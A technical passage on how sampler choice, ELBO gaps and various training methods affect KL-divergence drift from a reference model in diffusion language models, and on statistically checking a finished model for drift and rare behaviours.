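For a diffusion model, the path also depends on the sampler, and deployed samplers usually differ from the random-order one that the ELBO describes. The choice of sampler can greatly change the output, depending on the task. In *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the same frozen network on Sudoku with several rules for choosing which position to fill next. It solved 7% of the puzzles in random order, 19% when it filled the highest-confidence position first, and 92% when it chose the position with the largest margin between its two most likely tokens. On 3-SAT, a logic task, all these rules scored between 87% and 88%.

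Block size also affects accuracy. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that when LLaDA-8B filled positions by confidence, it solved 77.2% of GSM8K mathematics problems using blocks of 32 tokens and 23.9% without blocks.

Under a different sampler, the ELBO may no longer be a lower bound. In the two-token model, suppose the sampler first fills the position where the model is more confident, choosing the left one in a tie. The trained model is equally confident about both positions at the start, so the sampler always fills position 1 first and writes BB with a probability of 0.005. The log-probability of BB is then −5.30, but its ELBO is −2.66, about 2.6 nats higher.

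The true divergence under this sampler is 1.27 nats, because the model now writes AA 98% of the time instead of splitting its output between AA and BB. The ELBO difference is still −1.31, because the ELBO treats AA and BB alike.

Temperature causes a similar error. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the trained network gives one of them a probability of 0.6 where the reference network gives it 0.5. The divergence between these unmodified probabilities is 0.02 nats. At a temperature of 0.2, the trained model picks that token 88% of the time and the reference model still 50%, so the divergence is 0.33 nats. A developer who computes the path divergence from the unmodified probabilities would miss most of the drift.

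*Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025) derives corrected ELBOs for greedy samplers and for softened versions that choose positions at random but favour those where the model is more confident. These ELBOs remove the mismatch, but the difference between two of them can still be higher or lower than the true difference in log-likelihood, because each is only a lower bound.

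### Counting the choice of position

The sampler's full path probability has two factors at each step. Tang and colleagues, in the GDSD paper, write it in this form:

π(path) = product over steps of [probability of choosing these positions] × [probability of the tokens placed there]

The first factor is the same for the trained model and the reference model when the sampler chooses positions uniformly at random, so it cancels. If the sampler chooses by confidence, the factor depends on the network, and the two models can choose different positions.

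The inequality can fail if the sum leaves out the choice of position. Suppose a text has two positions, and the sampler first fills the one where the model is more confident. On an empty text, both models give B in position 2 a probability of 0.99, but the trained model gives A in position 1 a probability of 0.991 and the reference model gives it 0.989. After either of these first letters, both models repeat the letter in the other position with probability 0.99. The trained model therefore starts with position 1 and writes AA about 98% of the time, while the reference model starts with position 2 and writes BB about 98% of the time. The true divergence is 5.15 nats, but the divergence summed over tokens alone is only 0.0002 nats.

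Including the choice makes the inequality hold again, but the path divergence is now infinite because the reference model never starts on the left, so the inequality gives no useful upper bound.

Raajesh and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for reward training by making the choice of position random. They draw positions one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(v/τ), where v is the network's confidence and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the greedy rule. In the example above, with v as the log-probability of the likeliest token and τ = 0.5, both models start on each side about half the time and write nearly the same mixture of texts. The path divergence falls to about 0.0001 nats. The softened sampler has removed the drift itself, so this figure does not measure how far a model drifts if a developer later deploys it with the greedy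 rule.

The sampler's rule determines what the path divergence can guarantee:

| How the sampler chooses positions | Contribution of the choice | Path divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | zero | a finite ceiling |
| By a fixed schedule | zero | equal to the true divergence |
| At random, favouring confident positions | must be included | a finite ceiling |
| Most confident position first | infinite wherever the models disagree | no useful limit |

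These entries assume that each model gives nonzero probability to every token the other can generate. A sampler that keeps only the most likely tokens can break this assumption and make the divergence infinite under any rule.

A fixed schedule gives an exact result because each text then has only one path, which both models share. *Plan for Speed* (2025) proposes such a schedule for masked models that fills widely spaced positions first and then the ones between them. The number of passes per block therefore grows logarithmically with the block's length.

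The greedy rule also allows an exact calculation, though not through the path divergence. Each model has only one path to a given text, which is how Turok and colleagues can compute exact perplexities. The two models' paths may differ, so a developer can score the text along each model's own path and subtract one score from the other. In the example, the reference model reaches AA by putting A in position 2 with probability 0.01 and then A in position 1 with probability 0.5. Including the other texts gives the true value of 5.15 nats. This works for measurement, but training is harder because the greedy choice jumps from one position to another and has no useful gradient.

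The ceiling also depends on how the sampler defines confidence. Some samplers draw a token for every masked position, rank the draws by probability, keep the best few and mask the rest again. The discarded draws affect the path, so the simplest valid ceiling has to include them. With 256 tokens and two kept per step, the sampler makes 16,512 draws. If each draw contributes 0.01 nats, the ceiling is 165 nats, compared with 2.6 if only the kept draws counted. Ranking positions by the network's highest probability at each one avoids this, because the ranking doesn't depend on the draws.

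### What it costs to follow a path

Computing the path divergence takes one pass of the trained model and one of the reference model per generation step. A 256-token response written two tokens at a time has 128 steps, while ELBO-based training often uses two to four maskings. But the trained model already makes its 128 passes during generation, so if the developer saves its predictions, logging the path divergence requires only the reference model's 128 passes. These can run in parallel because the partly masked texts are already known.

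Using a random sample of steps reduces the computation further. The path divergence is a sum over steps, so adding up the terms for 8 of the 128 steps and multiplying by 16 gives an unbiased estimate. This estimate is noisier than the full sum, but it doesn't have the downward bias of sampled upper bounds on the log-likelihood.

Training takes more compute, since the developer has to differentiate through the passes. Raajesh and colleagues reduce the compute with StepMerge, an existing approximation that divides the path into segments and treats all the tokens filled within a segment as if the sampler had filled them at once. They use 32 segments and score 12 of them, chosen at random.

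Merging steps loses the guaranteed limit on drift, because the merged path comes from a different sampler than the one that generates the text. Raajesh and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the true and merged path distributions, but for 256 tokens and 128 steps, the first term of the bound alone is 256 · log 5, or 412 nats. Although the actual error may be much smaller, sampling real steps is a safer way to limit drift than merging them.

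### Evidence from text and images

Raajesh and colleagues tested whether including the choice of position helps a model learn. They trained LLaDA-8B on mathematics and programming and compared their method with SPG and with StepMerge applied to tokens alone. The accuracies are for 256-token responses:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 83.9% | 40.0% | 40.6% | 50.6% |
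| Path, tokens only | 83.3% | 39.1% | 39.9% | 50.1% |
| Path, tokens and positions | 85.9% | 42.2% | 43.1% | 52.8% |

Following the path is no better than SPG when the method ignores positions. Including positions adds two to three points at this length, and about four on MATH500 at 128 tokens. On GSM8K, final accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points across three random seeds, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains over SPG on Sudoku and Countdown at 256 tokens were less than one point.

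They also use a two-position example to explain why tokens alone are insufficient. The reward depends only on the first letter, and the network's confidence about the second position affects the reward only by changing which position the sampler fills first. The token-only gradient with respect to that confidence is exactly zero, even though adjusting it would raise the reward.

The method ran 290 training steps an hour on eight H100 chips, compared with 360 for SPG on the same chips, but it reached SPG's final GSM8K accuracy in about 15 hours, while SPG took 18. DCoLT, an earlier method that trains a separate module to choose positions, ran 48 steps an hour when it followed every step of the path. None of these results measure drift, because Raajesh and colleagues trained without a KL penalty.

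*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with ELBO estimates converged up to 4.68 times faster than FlowGRPO, a method based on path probabilities. The model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuned to place the requested objects in its images and scored on the GenEval benchmark.

Most of that speedup came from switching to a deterministic sampler, which needed about 10 steps instead of 40. With a sampler that adds noise at every step, as FlowGRPO's does, the ELBO method was only 1.24 times faster. Path-based training can't use a deterministic sampler, because without noise each step has only one possible outcome and the Gaussian step probabilities are undefined. With the same training objective and noisy sampler, the path-based version scored slightly higher than the ELBO version (0.92 against 0.90),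 but the ELBO version scored 0.96 with the deterministic sampler.

Choi and colleagues also compared three ways of weighting the noise levels in the ELBO. Training was unstable only with the weighting that corresponds to a KL divergence between paths. The other two worked well, but changing the weights makes the score no longer the standard bound on the log-likelihood, so the score that works best for learning from a reward can be poor for limiting drift.

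A developer can use an ELBO from a few maskings for the reward term and the path divergence from a sample of real generation steps for the penalty. Neither study tried this combination. It should suit masked language models better than image models with deterministic samplers, because a masked model that draws its tokens at random still has well-defined step probabilities.

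## Building the reference model into the training target

The best model under a KL penalty gives each text y the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and divided by a constant Z. Some methods drop the separate penalty and fit the model to this distribution directly. The reference model is then part of the training target, so drift depends on how well the model fits that target when the likelihoods are only bounded. One approach selects among the reference model's own texts and needs no likelihoods.

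### Learning from preference pairs

Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β · d(y) + β · log Z, with d(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The constant log Z is the same for both responses and cancels, so training can minimise

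−log σ(β · [d(y_w) − d(y_l)])

over a fixed set of choices. *LLaDA 1.5* adapts this loss to masked diffusion models by replacing all four log-likelihoods with ELBOs, which turns d(y) into the ELBO margin m(y) = L_π(y) − L_ref(y).

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that β · m(y) equals the reward up to a constant for every text. By the gap identity, the true log-ratio is then

d(y) = r(y)/β − constant + g_π(y) − g_ref(y)

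The result is the intended optimum with each text's probability multiplied by exp(g_π(y) − g_ref(y)), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-letter model, AA looks 7 times as likely as AB based on the ELBOs, but it is actually 50 times as likely. The reference model gives both texts the same probability, so a developer whose rewards set a target ratio of 7 could get a ratio of 50 with no remaining loss on that pair.

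The rescaling removes any excess gap that all responses to a prompt share, so only variation in the excess gap matters. If g_π − g_ref varies by at most D nats among those responses, the trained model's KL divergence from the intended optimum is at most D²/8 nats. This bound is 0.125 nats when D is 1 and 12.5 nats when D is 10.

*LLaDA 1.5* claims that the ELBO's bias is negligible and argues that the loss's symmetry and the smoothness of σ reduce any remaining error. Symmetry reduces only the part of the error that the preferred and rejected responses share. Smoothness limits how much an error changes the loss, but not how far the model moves when it minimises that loss.

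Preference data often contain only one choice for each pair. The loss on that pair then has no finite target, because it keeps falling as the score difference grows. Training can lower the loss by reducing the rejected response's ELBO, which may widen the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood without making the response less likely.

### Noise in the preference score

The mathematical analysis in *LLaDA 1.5* covers the noise from random maskings, not the bound gap. Call β · [m(y_w) − m(y_l)] the preference score. Its estimate is correct on average, but log σ is concave, so noise makes the estimated loss too high on average. The paper proves that this bias is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated score. It also proves that the noise increases the variance of the loss on a pair by at most four times the average variance of the estimated score. Because the curvature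 of log σ never exceeds 1/4, the bias is also at most an eighth of that average variance.

The training method, VRPO, adds more maskings to the two measures mentioned earlier, shared masks and a separate masking level for each masking. The paper tested these choices on LLaDA-8B:

| Maskings | Masking levels | Same maskings for both models | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
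|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 8 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

With eight maskings, the bias in the loss is at most about 0.125, while the loss itself starts at log 2, or 0.69. Using separate maskings for the two models raises the variance a thousandfold, but it lowers the GSM8K score by less than a point and gives the best result on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how accurately training estimates the log-ratios.

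The final model, LLaDA 1.5, trained for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. Its score rose from 78.6% to 83.3% on GSM8K and from 62.2% to 66.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The extra training took less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. These gains show that ELBO-based preference training can improve a model, but they don't measure its drift.

### Treating rewards as targets for the log-ratio

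The same formula works with automatic rewards. If a model writes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracting the group average removes log Z, so at the optimum

d(y_i) − average d = (r_i − average r) / β

RSPO, which Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, trains towards this target with ELBOs. It divides each margin by the number of tokens N and subtracts the group average to get a relative score s_i. Where FPO multiplies ∇L_π(y_i) by the advantage A_i, RSPO multiplies it by

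A_i − λ · s_i

This factor shrinks as the score approaches A_i/λ and changes sign beyond it. All the scores are zero at the start of training, so the first update is an ordinary policy-gradient update.

The published λ of 0.01 sets a target very far from the reference model. The scores of a correct response with reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0 should differ by 100 nats per token, or 25,600 nats over 256 tokens. This corresponds to β = 0.00004 in an ordinary KL penalty, so the target would not keep the model near its reference even if the likelihoods were exact.

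The weak correction still affected training on Sudoku. With λ = 0.01, the reward was highest and the relative scores spread least. Without the correction, the reward levelled off at a lower value and the scores spread widely. The reward was also lower with λ = 1.

Subtracting the group average also hides a useful warning, because the average margin over the model's own responses is the measured divergence. With exact likelihoods, the relative scores determine this average because probabilities must add up to 1. ELBOs can all fall together without changing this loss. In a Sudoku run without centring, the average margin had a typical size of 0.114 nats per token, or 29 nats over 256 tokens. A developer who uses RSPO should log this average before subtracting it.

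Yu and colleagues instead monitor the variance of the scores. Half the variance of the log-ratio approximates the KL divergence when the models are close, but they warn that their measure isn't an exact KL estimate. In the two-letter model, half the variance of the ELBO margin is 0.04 nats, while the true divergence is 0.62.

With 256-token responses, LLaDA-8B trained with RSPO scored 92.1% on Sudoku and 78.8% on Countdown. The best baselines in the paper scored 25.6% and 52.0%, but the comparison omits ESPO and SPG, which are much stronger than those baselines. Yu and colleagues also chose the reported checkpoint by its test accuracy.

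### Weighting texts by their reward

Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, avoid the reference model's likelihood by letting the reference model help write the training texts. Their objective penalises divergence from both the previous model, with coefficient λ, and the reference model, with coefficient β. The optimum π* is a weighted geometric mixture of the two models' distributions, multiplied by exp(ψ · A(y)), where ψ = 1/(λ + β). Minimising KL(π*, π) is then the same as minimising

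−E[exp(ψ · A(y)) · log π(y)]

where y comes from the mixture. The weights depend only on rewards, so the sole likelihood in the loss is the current model's. GRPO needs likelihoods for the current, previous and reference models.

An ELBO is much safer in this loss than in DPO's, because training only raises it. As with DiPOD's self-distillation, training to within ε nats of the best possible value keeps both KL(π*, π) and the trained model's average gap, here measured on texts from π*, at or below ε. This bound does not depend on the reference model's gap. It does assume that the texts come from the mixture, whereas in practice the method mixes the two networks' token predictions at each step, which only approximates a mixture of their distributions over finished texts.

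The resulting guarantee is also weaker than an ordinary KL limit, because KL(π*, π) swaps the two models, as k3 in the loss does. A limit of 0.02 nats allows the trained model, in 2% of its responses, to do something that π* never does.

The published experiments lose most of these advantages because they set β to 0, which removes the reference model, and use d1's one-step score, which isn't a bound. They also add a term that lowers the likelihood of poorly rewarded responses. With 256-token responses, LLaDA-8B scored 51.2% on Countdown with this term and 13.7% without it, below the untrained model's 19.5%. The positive weights alone only weakly distinguish success from failure. At ψ = 1, a response with reward 0 still gets 37% of the weight of one with reward 1.

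The computational saving is real but moderate. A training step took 81 seconds on four A100 chips, compared with 104 for d1.

### Matching the network's predictions

GDSD, which Tang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, works with the denoiser, meaning the network's predictions for the hidden tokens of a partly masked text x. It never computes a likelihood for a whole text. Let p(y | x) be the product of the probabilities that the network gives the tokens of y that are hidden in x. The method defines a teacher by taking the previous model's p(y | x), mixing in a little of the reference model's, and multiplying by exp(ψ · A(y)). It then trains the current network to match the teacher.

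The practical loss is the average, over texts y and random maskings x, of

(log p(y | x) − log p_old(y | x) − ψ · A(y))² + β · (log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x))²

where p_old belongs to the previous model and p_ref to the reference model. The exact teacher also has a normalising constant that nobody can compute. One version of GDSD ignores it. The other, centred version subtracts from each token's log-probability the average over the whole vocabulary, which cancels the constant.

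The accuracies below are averages over response lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

| Model | Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | untrained | 15.7% | 18.7% | 75.9% | 37.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | ESPO | 86.0% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 39.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | GDSD | 89.4% | 83.1% | 85.4% | 40.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | GDSD, centred | 91.0% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Dream-7B | untrained | 8.5% | 11.2% | – | – |
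| Dream-7B | ESPO | 71.8% | 66.8% | – | – |
| Dream-7B | GDSD | 81.3% | 67.5% | – | – |
| Dream-7B | GDSD, centred | 91.4% | 83.5% | – | – |

The gains over ESPO are large on Dream and small on LLaDA. They show that reinforcement learning for these models doesn't need an ELBO, but they don't show that the ELBO's gap caused ESPO's weaker results.

#### A teacher that the network cannot copy

The network predicts hidden tokens independently, so it can't express the dependence between them that a reward for the whole text usually creates. Tang and colleagues assume that the teacher's predictions also split into separate tokens. Suppose the previous model writes two letters at random, only AA earns a reward of 1, and ψ = 2. The intended optimum produces AA 71% of the time, but minimizing the loss with both letters hidden produces it only 64% of the time. Minimizing the loss can therefore miss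 the intended optimum even without a bound gap.

#### What agreement on random maskings implies

The reference term is stricter than a penalty on the ELBO margin because it squares the difference for each masking separately, so a rise under one masking can't cancel a fall under another. If the two networks made the same predictions for every partly masked text, they would produce the same outputs with any sampler.

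A small but nonzero average difference guarantees much less, because sampling produces different partly masked texts from those used to compute the loss. During training, Tang and colleagues generate 256 tokens in consecutive blocks of 32, so every partly masked text in sampling has complete blocks to the left of the current one and fully masked blocks to its right. If the loss masks the whole response at a random level, fewer than 1% of its maskings have this form, so nearly all of the penalty is computed on texts that never arise in sampling.

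The model uses the same weights for both kinds of text, so a change in its predictions on one will often change its predictions on the other. But no inequality gives a limit on drift from the average difference on random maskings. A developer who needs such a limit would have to use the path divergence instead.

The published coefficients are also too small to keep the model close to the reference. The previous model is replaced regularly, so over a long run only the reference term limits drift, with an effective penalty of β/ψ per nat. On Sudoku, β = 0.001 and ψ = 10, so the penalty is 0.0001 per nat. Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, that penalty would allow a divergence of up to 10,000 nats even with exact likelihoods.

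### Selecting from the reference model's own texts

Best-of-n sampling leaves the reference model unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of returning a text y as

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the probability that a single response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. If no two texts have the same reward, F(y) − F⁻(y) is π_ref(y), and it follows that no text becomes more than n times as likely as before. They also prove that

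KL(best-of-n, π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Many earlier papers had treated this bound as an equality. It is nearly exact when every individual response is very unlikely, but otherwise it can be far too high. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, whatever n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to tied rewards and infinite sets of responses, assuming that the selection affects a response only through its reward.

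| n | KL at most (nats) | A one-in-a-million behaviour becomes at most | Win rate against the reference at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a million | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 in a million | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 in a million | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

Best-of-16 limits rare behaviour far more strongly than its KL divergence alone would. A general model with the same divergence, 1.84 nats, could show a one-in-a-million behaviour in 16.5% of its responses. Best-of-16 can't show it in more than 16 in a million, because at least one of the 16 draws would have to contain the behaviour. This limit holds even if the reward errors are heavy-tailed.

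The guarantee doesn't require computing likelihoods, so the gap between the bound and the true likelihood doesn't affect it. It holds for each prompt separately and for any sampler, including one that fills positions in order of confidence, as long as the n draws are independent and "the reference" means the same model with the same sampler.

The disadvantages of best-of-n sampling are that every answer takes n generations, the reward must be available when the model is in use, and selection can only return answers the reference model already generates. With a perfect checker, best-of-16 solves a puzzle 94% of the time if the model solves it in 16% of single attempts, but only 1.6% of the time if the model solves it in one attempt in a thousand.

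#### Training on the selected texts

A developer can avoid the repeated generation by training a model on the selected texts. GRAFT, from Anil and colleagues, does this for diffusion models. Its simplest form accepts each output y from the reference model with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted outputs are exact samples from the KL-regularised optimum. At β = 0.1, however, it accepts an output whose reward is one point below the maximum only about once in 22,000 times.

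Other acceptance rules waste fewer samples. Anil and colleagues prove that any rule favouring higher rewards produces the KL-regularised optimum for some reshaped reward. For best-of-n, the reshaped reward is proportional to log F(y). The acceptance rate also bounds the divergence. If the rule keeps one text in 16, no text becomes more than 16 times as likely, so the divergence is at most log 16, or 2.77 nats.

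GRAFT then trains the model on the accepted samples in the standard way. The experiments cover images, layouts and molecules, not text. A variant called P-GRAFT trains only the noisier steps and uses the reference model to finish the generation. P-GRAFT improved Stable Diffusion v2's score on a measure of how well images match their prompts by a relative 8.81%.

The certificate applies to the selected texts, not to the model trained on them. Suppose a trained copy imitates the selection in 99% of its responses, and in the other 1% does something the reference model does once in a billion responses. Best-of-16 would do it at most 16 times in a billion, while the copy does it ten million times in a billion. The copy's average loss on the selected texts is still only 0.01 nats per text higher than a perfect copy's. That difference is too small to notice against a typical loss of hundreds of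 nats, so a developer has to test the copy's own outputs.

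## Checking a finished model for drift

The claim that a model stayed near its reference can be tested only if it is specific, such as "on these prompts, with this sampler, the trained model is within 2 nats of the reference model". An upper bound on the divergence below 2 nats confirms this claim, and a lower bound above 2 nats refutes it. Without either bound, the claim is unproven, even if the training log looks smooth.

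### Fixing the sampler

Both models should run with the sampler that users will get, including its order rule, block size, number of steps, temperature and stopping rule, because changing one of these settings can greatly change the output. *CaRE Compute-aware Remasking Evaluation Protocol for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which LLaDA-MoE, a masked diffusion model with about a billion active parameters, continued web texts. The continuations were compared with human writing using MAUVE, a score on which 1 is the best possible match. With the same weights, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 raised the score from 0.547 to 0.934. The test used a single random seed, but the difference is large.

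Training and evaluation often use different settings. Ou and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B at a temperature of 0.9 and evaluated it at 0, so a divergence logged during training applies to output sampled at 0.9, not to the output they scored. At temperature 0, LLaDA's confidence-based sampler gives only one response to each prompt. The KL divergence between the finished model and the reference model on that prompt is then zero if their responses match and infinite if they differ at all, whether in a comma or in the answer.

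A developer can also make the likelihood exact by fixing the order in which the model fills positions. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA as if it were an autoregressive model, strictly from left to right. With that order, the KL divergence is an exact sum over tokens. The trained model can still fill several positions at once, which many developers would want for speed, but the exact figure then no longer describes the deployed model.

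Checking DiffusionGemma for drift also requires choosing how many steps the reference model runs. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning writes well with up to 192 steps per block, but often falls into repetitive loops with the final sampler's limit of 48. If that checkpoint is the reference and both models use 48 steps, low drift means the finished model has stayed close to one that often repeats itself. A developer who wants to preserve the checkpoint's good behaviour should compare against its output at 192 steps, and will probably have to rely on samples.

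The sampler also determines which method can give an upper bound on the divergence:

| Deployed sampler | Source of an upper bound |
|---|---|
| Random order, one position at a time, temperature 1 | measured divergence plus an upper estimate of the trained model's gap, or path divergence |
| Random choice that favours confident positions | path divergence, including the choice of position |
| Most confident position first, tokens drawn at random | exact scores along each model's own path |
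| Most confident position first, temperature 0 | none that is useful |

DiffusionGemma's recommended sampler belongs with the last row. It draws tokens at random during the intermediate steps, but its final output is the network's top prediction at every position. If the two models' top predictions can differ after the same history, the last step makes the path divergence infinite.

### Measuring the divergence and its error

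The texts should be new responses from the finished model to prompts outside the training set. Texts left over from training come from earlier versions of the model, and this alone can make the measured divergence negative. The prompts should resemble those that users will send, and the developer should choose them before seeing any results.

For each text, the developer computes the ELBO margin L_π(y) − L_ref(y), using the same maskings for both models. The average margin is the measured divergence. The developer should report it in nats per response, not divided by length, and should not replace it with the squared or exponential estimators, because they hide negative averages.

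The standard error is the standard deviation of the margins divided by the square root of the number of texts. If the standard deviation is 10 nats, 1,000 texts give a 95% interval of about ±0.6 nats, and narrowing it to ±0.1 nats takes about 38,000. If each prompt has several responses, the developer should average their margins first and treat each prompt as one observation, since responses to the same prompt tend to be alike.

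This interval can miss rare, large departures. Suppose 1% of responses each contribute 100 nats and the rest contribute nothing, so the true average is 1 nat. A sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of containing none of the large ones, in which case the estimate and its apparent error would both be zero.

#### Looking for negative values

If the whole interval lies below zero, a larger gap in the trained model or a mismatched sampler has distorted the measured divergence. The developer then can't cite that measurement as evidence against drift, though the model may not have drifted.

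The same test works within groups of prompts. The KL divergence can't be negative on any prompt, so its average over any group chosen in advance can't be negative. Suppose the measured divergence averages −4 nats on mathematics prompts and +6 nats on an equal number of chat prompts. The overall average of 1 nat looks normal, but the trained model's gap must be at least 4 nats on mathematics, and so at least 2 nats overall. Adding the gap to the measured divergence gives an upper bound of at least 3 nats, which is too high to confirm a claim that the divergence is at most 2 nats. A developer who tests many groups should use a stricter threshold, because some groups will have negative averages by chance.

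### From a measured divergence to a limit on behaviour

The true divergence is at most the measured divergence plus the trained model's average gap, provided the gap is not underestimated. An importance-weighted bound may underestimate the gap because it gives only a lower limit. For short texts from the random-order sampler, scoring each text along its recorded generation path can give an estimate that is not too low. For long texts, the path divergence is usually more practical, and it replaces both the measured divergence and the gap.

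The following figures are illustrative. A developer measures a divergence of 1 nat and finds that the trained model's average gap is at most 9 nats. The sampling error could add another 2 nats. The last two columns show how often the trained model could produce some unwanted behaviour, depending on what the developer knows about the reference model:

| What the developer counts | Divergence at most | Reference rate of one in a million | Reference rate known only to be below 0.1% |
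|---|---|---|---|
| Measured divergence alone | 1 nat | 9.5% | 22% |
| With the gap | 10 nats | 76% | no limit |
| With the gap and sampling error | 12 nats | 89% | no limit |

The hidden gap removes almost all of an already weak guarantee. The last column matters because a developer rarely has the roughly three million clean reference responses needed to establish a rate as low as one in a million. With only 3,000, the reference rate could be as high as 0.1%, and a divergence of 6.9 nats would then allow the behaviour in every response.

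To guarantee that a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 1% of responses, the upper bound on the divergence must be at most 0.08 nats. To guarantee that it stays below 0.1%, the bound must be at most 0.006 nats. The bound includes the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, which is about 20 nats for 128 tokens in a small pretrained model, according to Sahoo and colleagues' measurements. ELBOs are therefore unlikely to provide such a guarantee for responses of ordinary length.

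### What samples alone can show

A developer can also compare the two models' texts without computing any likelihoods. This works with every sampler, including those with no useful upper bound, but it gives only lower bounds on the KL divergence.

The simplest version uses a yes-or-no property of the text. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses are under 500 tokens, but 60% of the trained model's are. Discarding everything except this property can't increase the divergence, so the divergence must be at least

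0.6 · log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.95) = 1.1 nats

If these rates were exact, they would refute a claim that the model is within 1 nat. In practice, the developer should use the ends of the confidence intervals that bring the two rates closest together.

A classifier can search for differences that nobody thought to list. The developer trains it to tell the two models' texts apart and uses its score f(y) in the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

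KL(π, π_ref) ≥ E_π[f(y)] − log E_ref[exp(f(y))]

Any bounded score gives a valid lower bound if both averages are exact, and a better classifier gives a higher bound. The averages should be taken over texts the classifier was not trained on, because it can score well on its training texts by memorising them.

The second average is hard to estimate because rare texts can dominate it. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 50 to all 3,000 of the trained model's texts and 0 to all 3,000 of the reference model's. The formula returns 50 nats. But if the reference model produces a text with a score of 50 once in 3,000 responses on average, the true value of the bound is only about 8 nats (log 3,000). A sample of 3,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no such text.

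McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that better statistics can't remove this limit. If a method uses N samples from the reference distribution to compute a lower bound on the KL divergence, and that bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for any two distributions, then the bound is below log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. This holds even if the method has complete knowledge of the trained model's distribution.

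The proof uses an altered reference model, which draws each response from the trained model with probability 1/N and from the real reference model otherwise. The trained model's divergence from this altered model is at most log N. The chance that a sample of N responses from the altered model contains none from the trained model is at least one in four, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the real reference model. A method that is almost always right about the altered model therefore can't often give a divergence above log N for the real one.

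With 3,000 reference texts, the limit is 8.0 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Proving a divergence of 20 nats would take about 485 million texts. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the corresponding result for a method that has only n samples from each distribution. Neither result applies to methods that use the reference network's probabilities, such as the path divergence.

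An estimate that is still high after allowing for sampling error is therefore good evidence of drift. A low estimate can't confirm that the model stayed near its reference, because the classifier may have missed the difference, or the difference may lie in texts too rare to appear in the sample.

McAllester and Stratos suggest instead estimating large values as the difference between two entropies, replacing each entropy with an upper bound that is easy to estimate from samples. They acknowledge that the difference between these bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The difference between two ELBOs has the same weakness.

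### Counting the behaviours of concern

Direct counts are the strongest evidence about a behaviour that the developer can name and recognise. If the trained model shows the behaviour with probability p, the chance of finding no cases in 3,000 independent responses is (1 − p)^3000. This chance is 5% at p = 0.1%, so finding no cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.1%. Finding one case raises this limit to 0.16%. In the illustrative example above, the upper limit from the divergence was 76% or more.

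The limit applies to the average rate on the tested kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour every time, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of finding nothing. A developer who worries about particular triggers has to include them in the test, and needs a separate test to measure how often the behaviour occurs when people try to provoke it.

The limit also depends on the detector. If an automatic judge recognises only 80% of cases, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The developer needs examples with known answers to measure the share the judge recognises.

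The same responses can be used to check for many behaviours with little extra work. If none of 100 behaviours appears in 3,000 responses, we can be 95% confident that all 100 have rates below about 0.25%. The counts give no limit for behaviours that weren't checked. An upper bound on the divergence covers those too, so a developer who has a tight one should report it alongside the counts.

### Side effects measured so far

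As of December 2026, no study appears to focus on forgetting, lost diversity or safety regressions in diffusion language models after reinforcement learning. The closest work on forgetting is Lu, Zhu and Clark's before-and-after test of DiffusionGemma on the general-knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, which found a loss of under one point.

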